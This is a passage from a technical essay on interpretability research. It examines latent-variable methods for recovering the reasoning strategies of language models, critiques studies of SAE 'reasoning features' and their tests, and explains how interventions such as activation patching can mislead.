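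Researchers call the result posterior collapse, which *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines as the posterior being the same for every input and equal to the prior. In our notation, q(z|x,y) equals r(z|x) for every solution. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues saw collapse in nearly all their training runs on text. They got the model to use the latent by gradually raising the weight on the divergence from zero and hiding some of the preceding words from the generator. On a standard set of news text, the divergence then made up 2 of a total loss of 101 per sentence. When the generator saw no preceding words, the divergence made up 15 of 125. *λ-VAE* (2026) still describes some degree of collapse in most practical training runs.

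Hiding earlier words is poorly suited to reasoning because each step of a solution depends on the steps before it. Altabaa and Lafferty instead change the training objective without weakening the generator.

### Making the choice of strategy worth encoding

The first change is to divide the reconstruction term by the base model's average loss. A generator that ignores z then scores 1 on average, and a score of 0.4 means 40% of the base model's loss remains once z is known. In the sum example, the total loss is now 1 if the generator ignores z and 0.693 if it uses z, so the two are no longer equal.

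But this depends on the number of strategies. With three equally likely strategies, the divergence is ln 3, or 1.10, and ignoring z again gives a lower loss. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore also multiply the divergence by a weight β and try values below 1. With β = 0.1, using z to choose among three strategies adds only 0.11 to the loss.

The second change is to weight the tokens. If $b_t$ is the base model's surprisal at token t and a solution has T tokens, the weight is

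$$a_t = \frac{\alpha}{T} + (1-\alpha)\,w_t, \qquad w_t \propto b_t^{\gamma}.$$

The constant of proportionality keeps the average score for ignoring z at 1. A larger γ concentrates the weight on surprising tokens, and α sets how much weight all tokens share equally. The idea is that a model is most uncertain where it could continue in several ways, and that strategies tend to diverge there.

Weighting matters once the solution contains uncertainty about more than the strategy. Both solutions to the sum have 22 symbols. Suppose the 21 symbols that don't determine the strategy each have a surprisal of 0.02. The table shows the loss when z determines the strategy, with γ = 1 and α = 0 in the second row. Ignoring z gives a loss of 1 in every case.

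| Token weights | Share of base loss from the strategy choice | Cost of using z, β = 1 | Cost of using z, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 62% | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| Proportional to surprisal | 98% | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Inversely proportional to surprisal | 5% | 1.65 | 1.02 |

With equal weights and β = 1, ignoring z still gives a slightly lower loss than using it. Weighting by surprisal reverses this. With the inverse weights, which Altabaa and Lafferty use as an ablation, ignoring z gives the lower loss even at β = 0.1.

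Lowering β would also break the tie without either change. Under the standard objective with β = 0.1, the loss in this example is 1.11 if the model ignores z and 0.49 if it uses z. When solutions have equal length, dividing the reconstruction term by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as changing β. Normalisation makes a suitable β easier to find, but only the token weights change what the objective rewards.

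### Six tasks with an answer key

The benchmark has six task families with three strategies each.

| Task family | Problems | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| List summation | Four one-digit numbers | Adding from left to right; adding from right to left; adding in pairs |
| Sorting | Five one-digit numbers | Bubble, insertion or merge sort |
| Grid pathfinding | Shortest paths on a 6 × 6 grid | Right first; down first; alternating |
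| Linear equations | ax + b = c, with a from 2 to 9 | Subtract then divide; divide then subtract; inverse operations |
| Base conversion | Integers up to 255, into base 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Repeated division; via binary; decomposition |
| Multidigit addition | Two three-digit numbers | Carrying from right to left; partial sums from left to right; rounding |

A program picks a family, a problem and a strategy at random and writes out the solution. For 3x + 6 = 21, it might subtract first and write 3x = 15, or divide first and write x + 2 = 7. The design is crossed within each family because the strategy doesn't depend on the problem. A latent that responds only to the problem therefore can't be mistaken for a strategy variable.

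Altabaa and Lafferty trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on these solutions, along with models that started from random weights. They then froze each trained model and used it as the base model, sampling solutions from it to train the router, generator and posterior. The strategies to recover were therefore ones the researchers had just taught, in equal proportions. Strategies that a model picks up from ordinary text could be much rarer and harder to tell apart.

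Before training any latent, Altabaa and Lafferty tested whether the base model's hidden states contain the strategy. For each family and token position, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the strategy from the hidden state. The probes succeeded broadly across the families, especially at positions where the text expresses the strategy. They take this as evidence that the model represents its strategies internally.

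The base model commits to a strategy only when it samples the token at which the solutions diverge, so no earlier hidden state can contain the outcome. In the paper's example of sorting 5, 2, 8, 1, 4, bubble sort and merge sort produce the same first two lists, and up to that point even a perfect probe could not determine which one the model will use. After that, the probe can use what the model has already written. The base model evidently tracks the procedure it is carrying out, but these results don't suggest that it plans one in advance. The router does introduce such a plan, because the model draws z before the first token.

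### Carrying a strategy to a new problem

The main test, which Altabaa and Lafferty call analogical consistency, takes z from one problem and reuses it on another. The router draws z for a problem X, and the generator writes a solution Y. The generator then solves a second problem X′ from the same family with the same z, giving Y′. A parser identifies the strategy in each solution, and the score is

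$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{strat}(Y) = \mathrm{strat}(Y')\big].$$

If z from a left-to-right sum makes the model add the next list left to right too, the pair counts as a match. If the model ignored z and used its three strategies equally often, about one third of pairs would match. The test is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a plot of activations.

The second measure, distributional fidelity, is the share of generated solutions that are valid and follow a recognised strategy. With the standard objective, both Qwen models had high fidelity but poorly aligned latents. The modified objectives increased consistency while fidelity stayed high. Altabaa and Lafferty show the scores in charts without printing the values.

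Perfect scores for fidelity and consistency wouldn't prove that the model uses the latent, because a model that sorted every list by bubble sort would get both without using it. This probably didn't happen, because the training samples contain all three strategies and the posterior's values of z separated into clusters by strategy during training. Counting the strategies in the generated solutions would show whether it did. The counts would also give the right baseline for consistency, which is the sum of the squares of each strategy's share of the solutions. If the shares were 80%, 10% and 10%, a model that ignored the latent would score 66%.

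The inverse-surprisal ablation lowered consistency, as expected from the toy calculation. Across all the methods, runs with a lower surprisal-weighted reconstruction loss tended to have higher consistency. Unweighted reconstruction loss tracked consistency less closely for the variant that put all its weight on surprising tokens. Altabaa and Lafferty suspect that this variant neglects the other tokens, so they also tried combining surprisal weighting with some equal weighting.

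The grid for models that started from random weights had 504 training runs. It covered the six families separately and all together, twelve versions of the reconstruction term, β values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and two schedules for β. In the runs on all six families together, the modified objectives succeeded reliably when β was small enough, while the standard ones stayed weak at every β.

The weakness of the standard objective is surprising. If the choice among three strategies is nearly all that the base model leaves uncertain, its loss on a whole solution is about ln 3, or 1.10. Dividing by this loss barely changes the balance between the two terms, so the standard and normalised objectives should behave alike at the same β. The standard runs may have averaged the reconstruction loss over tokens, as training code often does. For a solution of 100 tokens, this would give the divergence 100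 times as much relative weight, so β = 0.01 would act like β = 1. The paper's formula sums over tokens, but its description of the baseline, "standard token reconstruction", could mean a sum or an average. If the runs did average, the standard objective may only have needed a smaller β.

When comparing methods, Altabaa and Lafferty report each method's best run across the values of β they tried. If "best" means most consistent, they used the strategy labels to select the model, though not to train it. Someone working on a task without such labels couldn't choose β this way.

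### One region, several meanings

Each Qwen model learned all six families with a single latent, z. The same region of z could stand for one strategy in one family and a different strategy in another. Altabaa and Lafferty call this latent multiplexing, as opposed to a "single global strategy codebook".

When the researchers pooled all the families, a linear classifier that received only z could not separate the strategies, but one that also received the task could. Suppose that positive values of one coordinate of z mean left-to-right addition in list summation and merge sort in sorting. No boundary in z can separate those two strategies, because they occupy the same region. But a classifier that also receives the task only has to distinguish merge sort from other ways of sorting.

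A 64-dimensional space could easily hold 18 strategies in separate regions, so the families probably overlap because the objective doesn't reward separating them. The generator always receives the problem, which shows whether the task is sorting or adding, so z is needed only to choose among three strategies. The router also receives the problem and could move each family to its own region without increasing the divergence, but this wouldn't improve the objective.

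The paper's theory describes the same freedom for individual problems. For example, z = 1 could mean left to right and z = 2 pairwise for lists that start with an even number, with the meanings swapped for lists that start with an odd number. Given the problem, z would carry exactly as much information about the solution as it would with fixed meanings. Altabaa and Lafferty call this weak recovery and reserve strong recovery for labels that keep one meaning across all inputs. Only a preference for simpler routers and generators can favour strong recovery. The high consistency within families suggests that the trained networks have this preference, perhaps because one rule for adding from left to right is easier to learn than two. Merge sort and left-to-right addition share few steps, so giving related strategies in different families the same z would do little to simplify the network.

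The benchmark can't show whether a latent could carry one strategy across tasks, because the second problem in analogical consistency always comes from the same family as the first, and no strategy label appears in two families. A few strategies from different families are similar enough for a first test. A researcher could take z from a right-to-left list summation, use it for multidigit addition, and check whether the model carries from right to left more often than with other values of z.

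A codebook would have the same freedom whenever the model sees both the problem and the prototype. Three prototypes would be enough for all 18 strategies, because prototype 1 could stand for left-to-right addition in one family, merge sort in another, down-first paths in a third, and so on. If the families were equally common, the prototype alone would narrow the 18 strategies to six, the task alone would narrow them to three, and both together would identify one. An analyst who named prototype 1 after looking only at sums would have a label that is correct for sums but wrong for every other family, while one who looked at all the families together might conclude that the prototype had no meaning.

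This is still an inference, and the pressures on a codebook differ in one respect. When a network picks exactly one of K prototypes and the prior treats them all as equally likely, the KL divergence from the prior is ln K whichever prototype it picks. Because this penalty is constant, it doesn't push the codebook towards collapse as it does a Gaussian latent. The generator could still learn to ignore the prototype, because it can already predict the solutions without one.

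### What the theorem assumes

Altabaa and Lafferty also prove a theorem about when training recovers the true strategy. They start by rewriting the objective, without the token weights, as

$$H(Y \mid X) - (1-\beta)\,I(Y;Z \mid X) + D + \beta P + \lambda C .$$

H is the uncertainty about the solution given the problem, which training can't change. I is the information z carries about the solution beyond what the problem reveals. D and P measure how badly the generator and router fit the posterior, and C penalises complexity. The information term vanishes at β = 1, which is why the sum example gives a tie. The objective rewards information when β is below 1 and penalises it when β is above 1.

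For β below 1, every possible way of assigning z to solutions then gets a score,

$$I(Y;Z \mid X) - \frac{A}{1-\beta},$$

where A is the smallest value of D + βP + λC that any available router and generator can achieve for that assignment. Suppose that the true strategy scores higher, by some positive margin, than every assignment that misrepresents the strategy by more than a chosen amount. The theorem states that the best solution under the objective then recovers the strategy to within that amount. With finite data the same holds for enough samples, and halving the margin quadruples the number that the theorem's bound requires.

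This argument depends mostly on the margin being positive. Assuming that comes close to assuming that the true strategy scores best, and Altabaa and Lafferty don't measure the margin for any of their trained models. The theorem also requires that the strategy be identifiable from the finished solution, which can fail even on simple tasks. For example, if the start and goal of a grid problem are in the same row, all three strategies give the same path. The latent in the theorem takes one of K values, which makes the theory closer to a codebook than the experiments are. But the theory doesn't cover the surprisal weights, and Altabaa and Lafferty describe it as preliminary, with no formal link yet to how training proceeds.

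The theory also identifies a possible failure that the benchmark hardly tests. If the router and generator can fit any assignment without penalty, A is zero and the score is just the amount of information the latent carries. A latent that records a solution's length or formatting then scores higher than one that records its strategy whenever it carries more information. Reducing the complexity penalty lets the model match the base distribution more exactly, but also brings the score closer to this case.

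For example, suppose a model opens its solutions with one of four equally common phrases and then uses one of two equally common strategies. The phrase carries ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the strategy carries ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A latent with only four possible values would lower the loss more by recording the phrase. If each choice takes a single token, the phrase accounts for 67% of the base model's loss with equal weights and 80% with weights proportional to surprisal, so the weighting makes the problem worse. Rare words and typos would get even more weight because they are the most surprising tokens.

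In the benchmark, a fixed program writes the solution from the problem and the strategy. The wording doesn't vary, so almost any information z carries about the solution must be about the strategy. Altabaa and Lafferty acknowledge that open-ended reasoning remains an open question. As an intermediate step, the program could write every strategy in several phrasings. The parser would stay the same, and the test would measure whether z carries the strategy or the phrasing to the next problem. The program could also choose strategies to suit the problem, such as insertion sort for nearly sorted lists. The ideal router currently picks among three strategies at random, so the experiments don't show whether it could learn when a strategy is appropriate.

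## Do features that fire on reasoning respond to its content or its wording?

Altabaa and Lafferty knew which strategy each solution followed because a program wrote the training solutions in fixed wording. Models that reason at length in ordinary language are harder to study. They tend to write "wait" when they go back over a step and "alternatively" when they try another approach, so a feature active at those words could be responding to the reasoning or only to the wording. Researchers have examined this mostly with SAE features, but the same question applies to prototypes.

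Researchers usually find "reasoning features" by contrastive selection. They run the model on text with and without reasoning, then keep the features whose activation differs most between the two. But the two sets of text also differ in vocabulary, format and often subject. If one consists of mathematics solutions and the other of web pages, a feature for equations will rank highly.

### A score built on ten words

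Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used a variant of this method. They fitted an SAE with 65,536 features to layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. They then looked for words much more common in such chains than in reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

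Their ReasonScore for feature i is

$$P_i\,H_i^{0.7} - Q_i .$$

P is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three after, and Q is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 to 1. A feature active near only one of them has H = 0, so its first term is zero. A feature equally active near two has H = 0.30 and keeps 43% of the term.

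The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. GPT-4o also grouped these features by how the model's text changed when the researchers amplified or suppressed them. The labels sometimes differ. For example, the researchers labelled feature 25953 as exploration, while GPT-4o labelled it as self-correction. A high ReasonScore can't show that a feature responds to more than the ten words, because the score increases with activity near those words.

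The steering results are more informative. Galichin and colleagues added a feature's direction to the hidden state, at twice the feature's maximum activation, while the model wrote its answer. They published results for seven features, six of which raised the score on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the score rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. The best score on MATH-500 was 95.4%, up from 93.2%. Galichin and colleagues consider this causal evidence that the features are responsible for reasoning behaviour.

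The MATH-500 gains are partly due to selection, because the researchers first tried all 46 features on that benchmark and took forward the nine that helped most, plus one that shortened the answers. The baseline is also unclear. The paper describes the unsteered scores on the three benchmarks as majority votes over four answers, but another of its tables gives the same scores as the accuracy of single answers. If they are single-answer scores, voting alone could explain much of the improvement.

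In one example, the unsteered model counts three r's in "strawberry" in a few sentences. The steered model rechecks the spelling several times and switches between two and three before settling on the same answer. Here, steering produced more text that looks like reflection but didn't improve the answer.

The words themselves do seem to matter. When the researchers banned the model from writing any of the ten, its AIME score fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. When they banned ten random words instead, it averaged 48.6%. Writing "wait" may be how the model starts to check a step, so a feature that only makes "wait" more likely could improve the reasoning without representing the check.

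Galichin and colleagues also searched for the 46 features in SAEs fitted to other combinations of model and text. They found none with the base Llama model on ordinary text, 4% with the base model on reasoning text, and 51% to 60% with the reasoning model on reasoning text. This is some evidence that the features aren't simple word detectors, since the base model was reading the same words. But the features originally came from the last combination, so features of any kind should match best there. Searching for randomly chosen features in the same way would show how much of the rise is specific to reasoning.

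### Inserting a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested contrastively selected features directly. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. Reasoning specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. Non-spurious correlation: it isn't active on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
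3. Semantic invariance: its activation is stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and computed Cohen's d,

$$d = \frac{\bar a_R - \bar a_N}{s},$$

the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. Averages of 3 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1.25 give d = 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. They kept the 100 features with the highest d.

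The researchers did this with two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the two lists of 100 shared only 11 to 32 features. Most of the selected features therefore seem to depend on the dataset, although the overlap is far larger than chance would produce among 16,384 features.

The next step, token injection, tests the second criterion. For each feature, the researchers found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted three of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight insertion methods in all, including inserting longer phrases and adding the words that usually come before a token, and used whichever had the largest effect. They again measured the effect with Cohen's d, this time comparing passages with and without the insertion.

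The table pools the layers and datasets for each model. The percentages were calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Any effect (d ≥ 0.2) | Features in the next test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 67% | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 83% | 91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 36% | 68% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 75% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 44% | 40 | 0 |
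| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 50% | 40 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues report results for 22 configurations. These appear to be 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset for the first three models, six for the other three, and two repeats that rank features in other ways. Their headline result, that a few inserted tokens activate 45% to 90% of features, covers only the first 14. The share was 43% in two of the Gemma 2 configurations, and 95% and 96% in the repeats.

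With 500 passages in each condition, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2, even in eight attempts, so taking the best of eight methods doesn't explain these figures. However, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, and a feature could show it while responding mainly to something other than the inserted words. Across the 14 main configurations, 74% of features showed some effect but only 44% showed a large one.

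It might be better to measure how much of the gap in activation between ordinary and reasoning text the inserted words close. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the researchers report a mean activation of 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted words closed 94% of the gap. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure they closed only 36%. A few very active features probably account for much of the difference between the two percentages. Fewer features responded to inserted words in this configuration than in any other, except the two with Gemma 2.

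### Jane's stickers

In the main configurations, 364 features showed no meaningful effect of insertion. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration, 248 in all, and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to try to refute the idea that the features track reasoning. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages on which each feature was most active, and it proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is text without reasoning that raises the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning passages. A false negative is a paraphrase of one of those passages that keeps the reasoning but lowers the activation below 5% of that maximum.

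Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It then gave a final verdict on each of the 248 features, and none passed.

Feature 1123 of Gemma 3 4B is a typical case. It activates strongly on a passage about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. The narrator examines the numbers and concludes that "the operation I need to perform is subtraction". Gemini proposed that the feature detects first-person sentences with words such as "first" and "next" and adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". To test this, it wrote a passage whose narrator looks after a colony's water supply and "first comprehensively filtered" the water, then thoroughly inspected the tanks. This activated the feature, although the narrator only lists finished chores. Gemini also rewrote the sticker passage without a narrator.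 The feature was nearly inactive on this version, although the solution still subtracts the 4 stickers Jane gives away from her original 7.

Both counterexamples suggest that the feature responds to a style of narration. It doesn't represent subtraction or problem solving in general. Gemini's description may not be exactly right, since the printed part of the sticker passage contains none of those adverbs.

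### Why sparsity could favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up such cues. They model a hidden state as

$$h = a\,v + b\,g,$$

where v is the direction of a cue that is the same in every reasoning passage, such as "wait", and g is content that varies randomly over n other directions. They assume that the SAE already has one feature for each of these directions and that all the directions are perpendicular. Without a sparsity penalty, it could rebuild h exactly. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations' sizes, the best code moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and removes those smaller than λ/2.

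For example, let λ be 0.5, so that every coefficient loses 0.25, and let the cue and the content both have length 1 in the hidden state. The cue has a single coefficient of 1, which shrinks to 0.75. If the content is spread evenly over four directions, its coefficients are 0.5 each and shrink to 0.25. If it is spread evenly over 16 directions, its coefficients are 0.25 each and all shrink to zero, leaving only the cue in the code.

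In the theorem, the content's coefficients are random, so a few large ones survive. Their expected total squared size is at most

$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where φ is the standard normal density. This limit falls roughly exponentially as n grows. With the numbers above, the exact share of the content's squared length that survives is 15% for 16 directions and 1.2% for 64, compared with 56% for the cue.

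The result depends on the assumption that reasoning varies freely in every direction. If a model represented the strategy of pairing terms from opposite ends the same way in every problem, that representation would also be a stable direction, and by the same argument the SAE would keep it. So the theorem explains why the SAE keeps a cue instead of a strategy if strategies have no stable direction, but it doesn't show that they lack one.

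The theorem also covers only how a fixed set of features encodes a hidden state. A real SAE learns its features and could devote some of them to common combinations of directions. The result also depends on how sparse the SAE is. The SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained has 86 active features on average. If content varied equally over 1,000 directions, the 86 largest coefficients would still hold about 40% of the content's squared length. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate.

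### Could any feature pass?

The criteria are strict enough that many useful features would fail them. A feature for months might be active on "March" but not on "the third month of the year", yet few people would call it spurious. The strictness makes sense for testing whether a single feature represents reasoning regardless of wording. But a feature that fails may still respond partly to content. It could be active on "wait" when the writer is about to correct a mistake, but not in "wait for the bus". Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such mixed features.

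They also don't include a positive control, a feature known to track a procedure, which the test should accept. Without one, we can hardly know whether the result of zero out of 248 is due to the features or the test. A control could come from models like those of Altabaa and Lafferty, trained on known strategies written in several phrasings. If a feature fired on merge sort in every phrasing, the counterexample search should accept it.

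Continuing a search until it succeeds also makes rejection more likely. Suppose each candidate counterexample has a 10% chance of working. With 50 candidates of each kind, Gemini would find three false positives and three false negatives about 79% of the time, even though the feature behaved correctly on 90% of the candidates. In practice, most searches were much shorter. About 75% finished within two rounds, although the paper reports this for 153 features instead of 248, without explanation. With a 10% success rate, fewer than 1% would have finished that quickly. Most of these features were therefore easy to fool, but the researchers would need a fixed set of test passages, written before anyone looked at the activations, to estimate how often each feature is wrong.

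The choice of passages may inflate the number of false negatives. The paraphrases start from the passages on which a feature is most active, so activation would tend to fall even in a new passage with the same reasoning. If a feature is inactive on 60% of ordinary reasoning passages, it isn't very surprising when it is also inactive on a paraphrase. The researchers could have measured how often unrelated reasoning passages fall below the same threshold.

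Whether a counterexample is valid also depends on Gemini's judgement, since the numerical checks measure only the activation. For example, one of feature 14872's false positives describes someone assembling a bookshelf who looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom, which is a simple kind of reasoning. In one of the feature's activating passages, the writer divides 17 candies by 2, gets 8.5, and then notices that nobody can hand out half a candy. The paraphrase gives 8 with 1 left over and omits the correction, so a feature for self-correction would rightly be inactive on it. Feature 14872 probably isn't a self-correction feature, because its other printed examples contain no corrections. Still, human checks of the counterexamples would make the verdicts more convincing.

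Other counterexamples are more convincing. Feature 444 is active on a passage about subtracting 27 from 100. Gemini's paraphrase keeps the first-person reasoning, including the need to borrow because of the zeros, but the feature is nearly inactive on the paraphrase. It seems to respond to nouns such as "process" and "problem".

The study also doesn't directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but chose features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, and they don't report how many features appear in both sets. Running the injection and paraphrase tests on the 46 features would show whether the study's findings hold for them.

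Their small steering experiment adds little evidence. They amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, also at twice the maximum activation, and describe the changes as minimal or harmful. The AIME score was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the score fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Galichin and colleagues had tried a range of strengths and many features before settling on theirs, so a fair comparison would allow the same search here.

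### Reasoning spread over many features

Even if no single feature corresponds to a strategy, a combination might. Suppose two features are either both active or both inactive when a model pairs terms, and exactly one is active when it keeps a running total. If all four patterns are equally common, each feature is active half the time under both strategies, so neither can distinguish the strategies alone, but together they identify the strategy perfectly. A researcher could look for such combinations by training a classifier on all the features and testing it on solutions with new wording.

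*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this kind of spreading in networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. The researchers fitted an SAE with 2,048 features and compared them with properties of each cell, such as whether its digit repeats in the row, column or box. For most of the leading features, the strongest correlation was at most 1.3 times the next strongest, so they didn't correspond to separate rules. But a digit that repeats in its row is often wrong and may repeat in its box too, so even a feature for one rule would correlate with several properties.

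Researchers in 2026 have drawn different conclusions from the work on reasoning features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) still cites ReasonScore as "direct evidence" that sparse features can reveal internal reasoning mechanisms. Lamsiyah and colleagues, in a survey (October 2026), treat steering a strategy and identifying its computation as separate achievements. They argue that researchers have to vary verbal cues independently of the operation a problem requires. They also describe a more promising approach by Demircan and co-authors (2025), who matched features to the variables of a known learning algorithm during a reinforcement-learning task. Researchers can define such variables mathematically, without relying on a list of words.

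*Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which cites Ma and colleagues, proposes fitting SAEs to chunks of text instead of single tokens. This should reduce the influence of individual words. A useful test would be whether a chunk-level feature is active when a model backtracks without writing "wait" or another common cue word. If so, the feature responds to more than those words, but not necessarily to a strategy, because a solver can backtrack within almost any strategy. A chunk-level feature could also respond to the subject of a passage, which all its words share.

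### The same tests for a prototype

Prototypes need the same tests because their names usually come from passages that contain both the method and its typical wording. The theorem about sparsity doesn't apply directly to hard selection, which has no penalty on the size of activations, but a limited codebook has a similar bias. A choice among 512 prototypes carries nine bits, which can capture at most about 12% of the squared length of content that varies equally and randomly over 100 directions. Recording whether a cue is present takes only one bit, so a codebook fitted only to rebuild hidden states would likewise tend to store the cue. Again, this holds only if the reasoning has no stable form, because recording which of three recurring strategies a model uses takes less than two bits.

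For a prototype that is either selected or not, selection rates can replace Cohen's d. Suppose a researcher has named a prototype "pairing terms from opposite ends". She takes N solutions that keep a running total and makes two versions of each, one with inserted words such as "pair" and "opposite", and one with equally common words unrelated to pairing. If s is 1 when the model selects the prototype anywhere in the text and 0 when it doesn't, the effect of the cue is

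$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(x_i^{\text{cue}}) - s(x_i^{\text{control}})\big].$$

If the model selects the prototype in 70 of 200 solutions with the cue words and 12 of 200 with the control words, the cue words raise the selection rate by 29 percentage points more than the control words do, and the prototype's name is doubtful. She should also record where the model selects it. Selection only at the inserted words suggests that the prototype detects those words, while selection at later tokens may mean that the words changed how the model processes the rest of the solution.

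The paraphrase test needs some rewrites that keep the pairing but change the wording, and others that change the method to a running total but keep as much of the wording as possible. The model should usually still select a prototype for pairing in the first kind but not in the second. To avoid the problems with Gemini's search, the researcher should fix the number of rewrites in advance, have people who can't see the activations check them, and report the rates. She should also start from randomly chosen pairing solutions, including those where the model doesn't select the prototype.

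With hard selection, a tiny change in the hidden state can also switch the prototype. In the four-prototype codebook with A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2), the state (1.05, 0.95) is nearest to A and (0.95, 1.05) is nearest to B, so a paraphrase can cause this switch while hardly changing the state. The researcher can detect such cases by recording how much closer the chosen prototype was than the runner-up. She should also check which prototype replaces it. If the same two or three prototypes cover the pairing solutions in all their wordings, the group may correspond to the strategy even though no single prototype does. She would have to choose the group on one set of solutions and test it on another.

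Blended prototypes have graded weights, so she can use Cohen's d, as Ma and colleagues did. But a prototype has to pass all the criteria, because it could pass the injection and paraphrase tests without carrying any information about the reasoning. Under the published formula for LC-FT, the prototypes get the same weights whatever the input, so they would pass both tests perfectly.

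## Does the model use the prototypes that fire?

A prototype that tracks a strategy across every subject, dataset and wording may still have no effect on the model's solution, so researchers also need interventions. Most interventions so far have been on models that reason in continuous latent vectors. The results often seem to conflict, partly because the experiments test different things.

### Decoding, removing and replacing

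Consider a word problem in which a choir has 4 singers, 3 more join, and each member then brings 2 friends to a party. A solver computes 4 + 3 = 7, then 7 × 2 = 14, then 7 + 14 = 21. Suppose a model holds the 14 in one of its hidden states. A researcher could establish any of the following:

- Decoding: a simple classifier can read 14 from the state.
- Removal: when she deletes the state, the model stops answering 21.
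- Replacement: when she puts in the state from a problem whose second result was 10, the model answers 7 + 10 = 17.

Decoding shows only that the information is present. Removal shows that the output depends on something at that position, but that may only be a vector of a familiar size. Replacement connects the output to the decoded value, because a merely damaged model would be unlikely to answer 17. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses this stricter criterion, which it calls flip-to-target, instead of measuring how far performance drops.

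Strategies are harder to test this way than numbers, because switching from a running total to pairing doesn't change the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. The researcher has to read the written solution to see whether the method changed, but many latent reasoning models write only the answer. For those models, she would have to look for the intermediate results (3, 6 and 10 for a running total, 101 for pairing) or choose problems that only one of the strategies can solve in the available steps.

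### How an intervention can mislead

Removal often puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) describes tests on models that reason about images with latent vectors. Replacing the latents with a single shared vector or with random noise hardly changed the answers. Setting them close to zero made one model variant repeat itself, and its accuracy collapsed. Testing only the last edit would have suggested that the model depended on the latents' content.

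*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an edited state divergent if it lies outside the states that occur naturally for the class it is meant to represent. Such a state can be harmless, but it can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in normal use and affects the output once active.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrated this with a network small enough to check by hand. In a version with three hidden units, the first and third copy the input and the second is always 0. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so the first has no effect. An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5.

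Patching means copying part of a state from one run into another. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the other run's value along the direction halfway between the first two units, the patch splits the first unit's difference of 4 equally between them. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though the first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is never active in a normal run. One of the paper's checks is to remove the disconnected part of the direction, which here is the first unit, and patch again. That leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears.

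Later researchers disagree about how often this explains results in real models. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report that Wu and co-authors disputed one of the cases that Makelov and co-authors attributed to a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz put more blame on how researchers choose the direction. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the small network, patching the direction above raises the output by 4, patching the third unit raises it by 4, and patching the one remaining direction lowers it by 4. The total is 4, the difference between the two normal outputs. Patching the first two parts together would raise the output by 8, twice as much as patching the whole state.

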